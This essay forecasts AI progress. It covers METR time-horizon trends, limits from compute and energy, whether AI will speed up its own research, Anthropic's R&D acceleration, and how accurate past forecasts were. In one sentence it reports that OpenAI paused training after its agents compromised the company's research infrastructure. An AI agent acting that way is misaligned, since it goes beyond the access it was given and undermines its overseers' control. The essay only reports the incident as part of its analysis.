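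A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The AI's 50% success rate applies to tasks of that length as a group, and its success rate on individual tasks varies. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded on a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who need longer than an employee who already knows the code.

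Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It was about four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. By then the doubling time seemed to have shortened. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this on four measures by fitting eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checking how well each predicted the later data. Progress had sped up on three of them: METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast.

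Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, which is based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The models had only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers had not been training them for those conditions. Progress did accelerate on the other three measures, but they mostly cover coding and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best, so Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to other kinds of tasks.

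By the spring of 2026, METR no longer had enough long tasks to measure the best models precisely. The suite it introduced in January (METR, 2026) contained 228 tasks, but only 31 took people eight hours or more. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) advised against taking the estimate literally. METR now describes any measurement above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable.

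### The November 2026 update

METR therefore added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models have time horizons of about a work week, and that these horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

They also tested judgement, because researchers must decide what is worth doing as well as do it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

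The models are improving at this kind of work too. A year earlier, METR had rated their evaluation designs "clearly below the bar", while it rated those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". But two grades are not enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish, so the best-measured trend covers the kind of work that AI companies can most easily train their models to do.

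Statisticians have checked the older data for errors, and the estimated growth rate has proved more reliable than the estimated time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could make all the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. No one has tested whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the human times for those tasks would be too short relative to the easier ones, and the true doubling time would differ from the estimate.

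Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how hard METR's tasks were for AI and found that difficulty hardly increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay from August 2026, goes further, arguing that no existing scale can show whether AI itself is improving exponentially, because one more unit on a scale may not always mean the same amount of extra ability. This is a good reason not to treat the horizon as a measure of intelligence. It matters less for predicting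 when AI will be able to complete a year-long project, provided that the trend continues at task lengths nobody has yet tested.

### Extrapolating the trend

If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every T months, then after t months it will be

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T).

If the time horizon doubles every T months, growing from H₀ to H takes T × log₂(H/H₀) months. A work year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times a 40-hour work week, so growing from a one-week horizon to a one-year horizon takes log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 20 months and end in the summer of 2028. At the older rate of seven months, it would take about 39 months and end in early 2030.

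Neither date is a forecast of AGI. An AI with a 2,000-hour horizon would complete about half of the well-specified software projects that would take a newcomer a year. That would be remarkable, but METR cautions that a long horizon does not mean an AI can do a job. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that no computer can score. METR also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when the work only has to pass automatic tests.

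The time horizon would still be under 2,000 hours at the end of 2036 only if its doubling time averaged more than 21 months, three times as long as METR measured for 2019 to 2025. METR's data isn't enough to predict whether growth will slow that much, because an S-curve looks like an exponential until it starts to bend, and small differences in the early data lead to very different estimates of where it will level off.

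### Real work inside OpenAI and Google

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks extrapolations like this start from the wrong data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he used figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. METR had not tested all the models, so he used horizons that others had estimated from the models' ECI scores. At 80% success, those were 33 times as long as the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as at Google. For *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, he calculated ratios of 111 and 114.

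OpenAI's own reports support him on the level of AI capabilities. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The success rate of its agents had generally risen between January and July, but in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, somebody had stepped in at least once. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, found that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

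A level 33 times lower would delay the extrapolation by only about five doublings (log₂ 33 ≈ 5), which would take 18 months at the current rate or 35 at the older one. Naam also compares the companies' figures with an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available from any company in September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies that the internal horizons at 80% success were only about 12 and 9 minutes. The table shows how long it would take to reach 2,000 hours from three starting points, counting from November 2026.

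| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (METR, 50% success) | 5.6 | 20 months (2028) | 39 months (2030) |
| 1.2 hours (33 times shorter) | 10.7 | 38 months (2030) | 75 months (2033) |
| 12 minutes (OpenAI's real work, 80% success) | 13.3 | 48 months (2030) | 93 months (2034) |

Every date in the table falls before 2036, so Naam's point about the level does not defeat premise 2, but slower growth could defeat it. If the doubling time were 14 months, a trend starting from METR's level would reach 2,000 hours in 2033, and one starting 33 times lower would reach it in 2039. Starting from 12 minutes, the trend would not reach 2,000 hours by the end of 2036 if the doubling time were longer than about nine months.

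Naam does dispute the rate. By his calculation, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. But at 3.6 months per doubling, the trend predicts only about one doubling in that time, and such estimates are noisy. The tasks may also have become harder, because OpenAI's researchers have been giving agents more complex and higher-level work as the agents improve. This would hold down the success rate even among tasks of the same length. Another year of figures from the same companies would be much better evidence, and if they still showed slow growth in real-work horizons, Naam would have a strong case.

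Naam's critics reply that ECI might not be the right measure. Part of the gap could come from converting ECI scores into time horizons, especially since METR's older suite could not measure long horizons reliably, but only a very large error would explain a factor of 33. Critics also reply that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic has not published comparable data, and a better model at Anthropic would not explain slow growth at OpenAI.

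The third reply, that some of the tasks are impossible, seems the strongest. Employees sometimes ask for things that can't be done, or that nobody could do from the instructions given. If this is true of 15% of tasks, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve with β = 0.7, that would make the 80% horizon about four times shorter, but the 50% horizon only about 30% shorter. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, no agent could reach 80%. OpenAI's figures somewhat resemble this pattern, since its agents succeed at nearly half of tasks lasting two to four hours but have an 80% horizon of only about 12 minutes. Human employees presumably don't complete 80% of what they are asked to do without help either, so a fair comparison would need their success rate on the same tasks.

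METR and OpenAI also measure task length differently, since METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI uses an AI classifier to estimate how long a task would take a person. If the classifier bases its estimates on an experienced OpenAI researcher, they will be shorter for the same task. These corrections could remove a good part of the gap, but they wouldn't explain why agents fail at three-quarters of complex inference coding. Real work seems considerably harder for AI than METR's tasks.

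### What could stop the trend before 2036

The computing power used to train AI models cannot keep growing at its present rate for ten years. If it grows 3.5-fold a year and a dollar buys 40% more computation each year, spending on the largest training run has to grow 2.5-fold a year. Starting from $1 billion now, the largest run would cost about $100 billion in 2031 and nearly $10 trillion in 2036, or around a third of current annual US GDP. *METR Time Horizons* similarly concludes that further scaling after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

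Electricity sets a limit at about the same time. If chips also become 40% more energy-efficient each year, a run that draws 100 megawatts today would need 10 gigawatts in 2031, the output of about ten large nuclear reactors. By 2036 it would need about twice the average electricity consumption of the United States. Chip production is also slow to expand because very few companies can make the most advanced chips and each new factory takes years to build.

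Companies may run short of money sooner than that. Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its forecast for capital spending in 2026 to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Two more years of 2.5-fold growth would take that above $1.2 trillion, far more than the company could pay from its profits. Investors have also become more nervous, and chip stocks lost about a quarter of their value in October and November 2026. Existing data centres can keep running when share prices fall, and companies will probably finish most of those under construction, so any effect on AI models would be delayed by a year or more. Companies that depend on investors to cover their losses would suffer most. A long slump could bring forward the slowdown otherwise likely around 2030, but two months of falling share prices are weak evidence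 of a long slump.

Data could also run short, because the supply of good human text is limited. In the scaling law, if D stops growing, the term B/D^β stops shrinking, and a larger model can't reduce it. Reinforcement learning gets around this limit in coding and mathematics, where a model can generate its own attempts and a computer can check them. It helps much less on tasks where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one, such as choosing a research direction. A data shortage would therefore be worst for the judgement tasks on which models are already weakest.

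Reinforcement learning may also have limits. Companies could increase it tenfold at little cost when it used only a small share of their computing power, but they can't once it uses much of that power. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would probably return to a doubling every seven months during 2026 or 2027. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months suggests that this had not yet happened, at least on tasks that a computer can score.

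Safety problems can interrupt progress too. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. When it later restricted work on its Astra model, researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models, so the restriction did little to slow the company's research overall.

None of these limits would stop progress completely, because better algorithms would continue to make models more capable. But algorithms would improve more slowly, since researchers need computing power to test their ideas, unless AI sped up the research enough to compensate. If the doubling time is seven months until the end of 2030 and 14 months after that, horizons on METR's tasks would pass 2,000 hours in early 2030, before the slowdown began. With the same doubling times, but starting from OpenAI's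 12 minutes at 80% success, agents would not be reliable at year-long real work until 2038.

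## Whether AI will speed up its own development

AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. If this produces better models, or produces them sooner, those models can speed up the research further. This feedback loop is the modern version of Good's intelligence explosion, so doubling times might not stay constant.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) focus on a feedback loop that runs through software alone. A company can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years to manufacture and install. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ.

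### A model of the loop

Economists often describe research with a formula like the one in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025):

growth rate of A = α S^λ A^(−β)

Here A is the quality of the software, S is the number of researchers and α is a constant. λ measures how much additional researchers contribute, and is usually below 1 because they duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. The ratio r = λ/β is the return to research effort.

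Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient then lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so S grows in proportion to A. The formula becomes simpler on a scale where each doubling of A makes the next percentage gain twice as hard to find:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(r−1)

Each doubling of A multiplies the effective research effort by 2^r and halves what a unit of effort achieves, so each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

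At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If the first takes one unit of time, the next ones take 0.87, 0.76, 0.66 and so on, and infinitely many doublings take a total of 1/(1 − 0.87) ≈ 7.7 units. With a first doubling of six months, A would become infinite in just under four years. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last, so the tenth takes about 6.5 times as long as the first. Progress never stops, but it keeps slowing. At exactly r = 1, every doubling takes the same time.

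The first case can't continue forever, because any task needs some minimum amount of computation, which limits how efficient software can be. The time needed for training would slow progress long before software reached that limit. At r = 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, the sixth doubling takes only three months, while a large training run can already take longer than that. Companies could get around this for a while by improving the same model repeatedly after pretraining. The easiest improvements would also run out, and r would eventually fall below 1. The practical question is how many doublings would happen before then.

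### Estimates of r

According to Chan and colleagues, the main evidence comes from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI and found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times as fast as it does today within about a year and a half.

These estimates are very uncertain. An earlier study by Erdil and colleagues also found that r might be high enough for the loop to accelerate, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, calls the evidence inconclusive. It notes that the study's model treats researchers' thinking as the only source of progress and leaves out experiments. This probably makes r look too high, because AI companies' computing power grew along with their staff, and some of the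 progress that a model attributes to additional researchers may have come from additional chips. In a software-only loop, the number of chips would stay the same.

### Whether AI labour can replace experiments

The main objection to the idea that AI will speed up its own development is that researchers must test new training methods, which takes computing power. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers but the same number of chips, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

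How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which a company increases its ratio of compute to staff when staff become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by designing smaller or better experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when software progress would accelerate without limit on a fixed amount of compute:

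- If σ > 1, it does so whenever r > 1, as in the simple model.
- If σ = 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by labour's weight in research. If labour and compute have equal weight, r must be above 2, which is higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates.
- If σ < 1, it does so only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu think this fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

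They then estimated σ from 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had bought far more of it per employee. This gave σ ≈ 2.6, which means compute and labor are easy to substitute for each other.

But the largest models grew too, so a near-full-size experiment became more expensive even as computation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many such experiments a company could run, instead of measuring its raw computing power, they estimated σ ≈ −0.1. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments.

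The loop looks plausible on one version of the model and nearly impossible on the other, and the data are too poor to decide between them. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of near-full-size experiments constant, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong.

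The underlying disagreement is about whether small experiments show what will work in large models. Scaling laws let researchers predict some things about large models from small ones, but some ideas that improve small models don't help large ones. If AI became better than people at extrapolating from small experiments, the same chips could run more useful tests, and the supply of chips would limit progress less.

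Work that AI cannot do is another possible bottleneck. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research could never go more than ten times as fast, however quickly AI did the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by treating research tasks as complements and separating two effects of better software. Greater efficiency gets more AI work out of each chip, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks only humans can do. In this model, efficiency helps less and less unless capability improves too. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so it describes a limit that would apply even if chips were plentiful.

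### AI's choice of experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether AI can get more out of each experiment, a skill the paper calls experimental research taste. To separate this skill from programming, it divides the work between two agents. The model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results but cannot run code. A fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, runs the experiments and reports back.

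The eight tasks cover subjects such as choosing pretraining data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The model has 40 hours of computation per task on a single H100, a high-end AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and limits. The baseline for each task is the best human attempt. If a model needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40, its compute multiplier is 2.

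Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. If this carried over to the research that AI companies do, it would be good evidence that AI labour can partly replace compute.

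It may not carry over. Newer models reach the experts' level much sooner, but models' final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. For a loop that has to produce better results than people could, the slower trend may be more relevant. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the problems themselves and designed the tasks to give quick, clear feedback. Every experiment ran on one chip, so TasteVal cannot show whether its results would hold at full size, the point on which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ.

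### Progress at Anthropic

AI already does much of the work inside AI companies. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. But a company could automate a lot of work without making faster progress if something else was holding it back.

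METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about the speed of progress, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises it. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

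Since October 2025, AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The evidence for a sustained speed-up depends a lot on Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

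METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. If METR is right, AI is already helping to speed up its own development. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

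Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That would be the most useful finding for choosing between Whitfill and Wu's two models, but Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. The 1.9 is therefore based partly on public evidence, but the 80% is mostly a judgement that readers have to take on trust.

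The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, with later posts). OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and few people attributed this to AI assistance. Anthropic's models didn't speed up in this way until late 2025. Each company has sped up once, by a similar factor, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. This explanation fits the public data well, including the smaller figure of 1.4 for all developers. If it is right, the acceleration was a one-off, whereas a strengthening feedback loop should speed up Anthropic's progress again in 2027.

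If AI did cause most of the acceleration, it must have sped up the researchers' own work by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) supposes that better algorithms and more training compute used to contribute equally to progress. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double. Algorithmic progress depends on labour and experimental compute. If these have equal weight and σ = 1, tripling it through labour alone takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, which she raises to perhaps ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

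This calculation assumes that labour can partly replace compute, so it is not evidence for that assumption. METR's finding would still count against the strictest version of the bottleneck, in which additional labour achieves nothing without more experiments. It would not rule out a higher limit on the speed of research, because when σ is between 0 and 1, more labour can speed up research substantially before the shortage of compute prevents further gains.

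Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that is crossed if progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

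### Pretraining loss at OpenAI

OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster since February 2026, which might be another sign that AI is speeding up its own development. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimated the change by fitting two straight lines to the losses of models going back to GPT-3.5, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The steeper line covers less than a year, and the loss alone cannot show whether larger training runs or better algorithms caused the faster fall.

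gw, who attributes the drop to two years of delayed human research, adds that OpenAI could also have increased the size of its training runs in several steps. The five or six months between the model at the start of the steep line and the latest one would have left time for this, since a very large run takes three or four months. Figures for how much compute OpenAI used to train each model would help to separate the explanations. If the loss fell much faster than compute growth could explain, better algorithms would have to account for the rest, though people might still have invented them.

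Even a real acceleration in pretraining may not make AI models more useful at the same rate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve but noted that it does not reflect reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a large difference to capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149.

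The reverse has happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke from its trend but broad capability indexes did not. METR has offered the hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, one model could predict text better than another but gain less from a long chain of reasoning. For now, OpenAI's loss is weaker evidence for the loop than the figures from Anthropic.

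### How r affects the dates

None of this evidence is precise enough to show whether r is above or below 1, and how fast A would grow depends heavily on the answer. The table shows how long A would take to double ten or twenty times if AI did all the research, r stayed constant and the first doubling took six months.

| r | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Twenty doublings (about a millionfold) |
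|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 15 years | 136 years |
| 0.9 | 7.0 years | 21 years |
| 1.0 | 5.0 years | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 3.7 years | 5.6 years |
| 1.2 | 2.9 years | 3.6 years |
| 1.9 | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

It would be hard to tell from the early doublings which row of the table applied. The second doubling takes 6.4 months at r = 0.9 and 5.6 months at r = 1.1, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Anthropic. Forecasts that include the loop are therefore very sensitive to their inputs. When Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's trend into an existing forecasting model, the model's probability that better research taste alone would produce runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%.

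The years in the table count from the day AI takes over all the research, and nobody knows when that will be. If it happened at the start of 2030, A would grow about a thousandfold by the end of 2036 at r = 0.9. At r = 1.1, it would grow a millionfold by the late summer of 2035, unless it reached one of the limits first. If the loop faded, AI progress would also depend more on additional computing power, which will probably become much harder to buy around the same time.

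## How well AI progress has been forecast

Trends like METR's give a date for AGI only if they continue, and forecasters have to judge whether they will. Since 2022, several groups have collected AI forecasts on precisely worded questions, and enough deadlines have passed to check how accurate the forecasts were.

### Benchmark scores

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 169 participants. Some were experts on subjects such as AI or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in geopolitical tournaments. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the AI progress that actually occurred:

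| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Events with a 10% probability sometimes happen, and these four surprises are weaker evidence of bad forecasting than four unrelated ones would be, because they all resulted from the rapid improvement of language models. The participants overestimated progress in climate technology, however. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters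 did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

People who followed AI closely did better over a single year. The website AI Digest surveyed 421 of its readers and followers around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
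| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. Some respondents had help. Dean and Lifland (2025) point out in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. That model had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24%. The respondents also expected unusually fast progress, and half of them thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

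A broader group was much too cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% within a few weeks of the survey closing, though the score is imprecise because there were only fifteen problems, of which it solved five.

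Forecasters also underestimated progress on FrontierMath. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an expert forecast of 55% accuracy by 2027 and 75% by 2030. The score had reached 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, had taken part in LEAP and predicted 32% for the end of 2026. Of the five formal forecasts he reviewed, three fell within his stated ranges and the other two were much too low.

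Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He had assumed that progress would fall between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but it stayed on the faster one. He had also misjudged percentage gains. Early in a benchmark's life, going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a tiny gain can signal much larger ones to come.

Forecasters were still making this kind of error in the spring of 2026, when LEAP's experts predicted that the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tasks would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. METR reported an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

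### Revenue

Even the AI Digest's respondents underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI found that this explains only part of the error. Tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion. The respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

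Todd thinks forecasters underestimated revenue in 2026 as well. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of the year, and he cites $100 billion for July. His figure may be too high. In September, the press widely reported $70 billion for OpenAI alone, but Axios reported in October that this number counted sales through partners in full (*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier.

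The superforecasters' $90 billion forecast was probably still too low. Todd gives about $65 billion for Anthropic in September, which brings the total with OpenAI's $50 billion to $115 billion. Anthropic also counts partner sales in full, and reducing its figure by the same proportion as OpenAI's would give about $46 billion, for a total of $96 billion. With the correction, however, Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 looks far too high.

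### The Millennium Prize Problems

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median estimate was that AI would solve such a problem in about 2054. In the summer of 2025, the median LEAP expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

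LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises the reasons panellists gave for their forecasts. Those with low forecasts thought the Millennium problems required deep new concepts, whereas AI could only apply known techniques. They pointed out that Olympiad problems take gifted teenagers an afternoon, while a Millennium problem can take up a whole career, and that people had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. Those with high forecasts cited rapid progress on mathematics benchmarks and a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half.

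AI then advanced quickly in mathematics. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about distances between points. One mathematician wrote in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that they would have recommended the result to a leading journal without hesitation, and bet that progress was not about to plateau. Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI had settled the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939.

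Even so, many people thought solutions to the Millennium problems were far off. In June, *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) reported new results that seemed to favour a more human approach to the equations of fluid flow. Shortly before the first solution, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* described AI as no closer than humans to solving the six remaining problems. OpenAI's Astra model had failed to solve them, though an OpenAI researcher thought more computing power might help.

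On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in a finite time. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and a model took another 17 to put it into a form that a computer could check. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November.

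The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on the fluid equations for almost a year, with a lot of help from AI, and OpenAI began its attempt after hearing rumours of a breakthrough. The resulting dispute over credit matters for questions about AI working independently, such as one on the forecasting site Metaculus (2024), where the median forecast from 17 users was December 2035. It matters much less for LEAP's question, which also counted substantial help from AI.

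LEAP's forecasts look more wrong than they were because of how the question defined a solution. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that LEAP would count a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute did, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the title, therefore put the chance for 2027 at 2%, and that forecast will almost certainly prove right. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median, mainly because he took Hassabis's remark seriously. But the two-year delay does not explain the panel's 60% for 2040. A proof published as late as 2037 could still have met that deadline, so the median expert saw a large chance that AI would need more than another decade.

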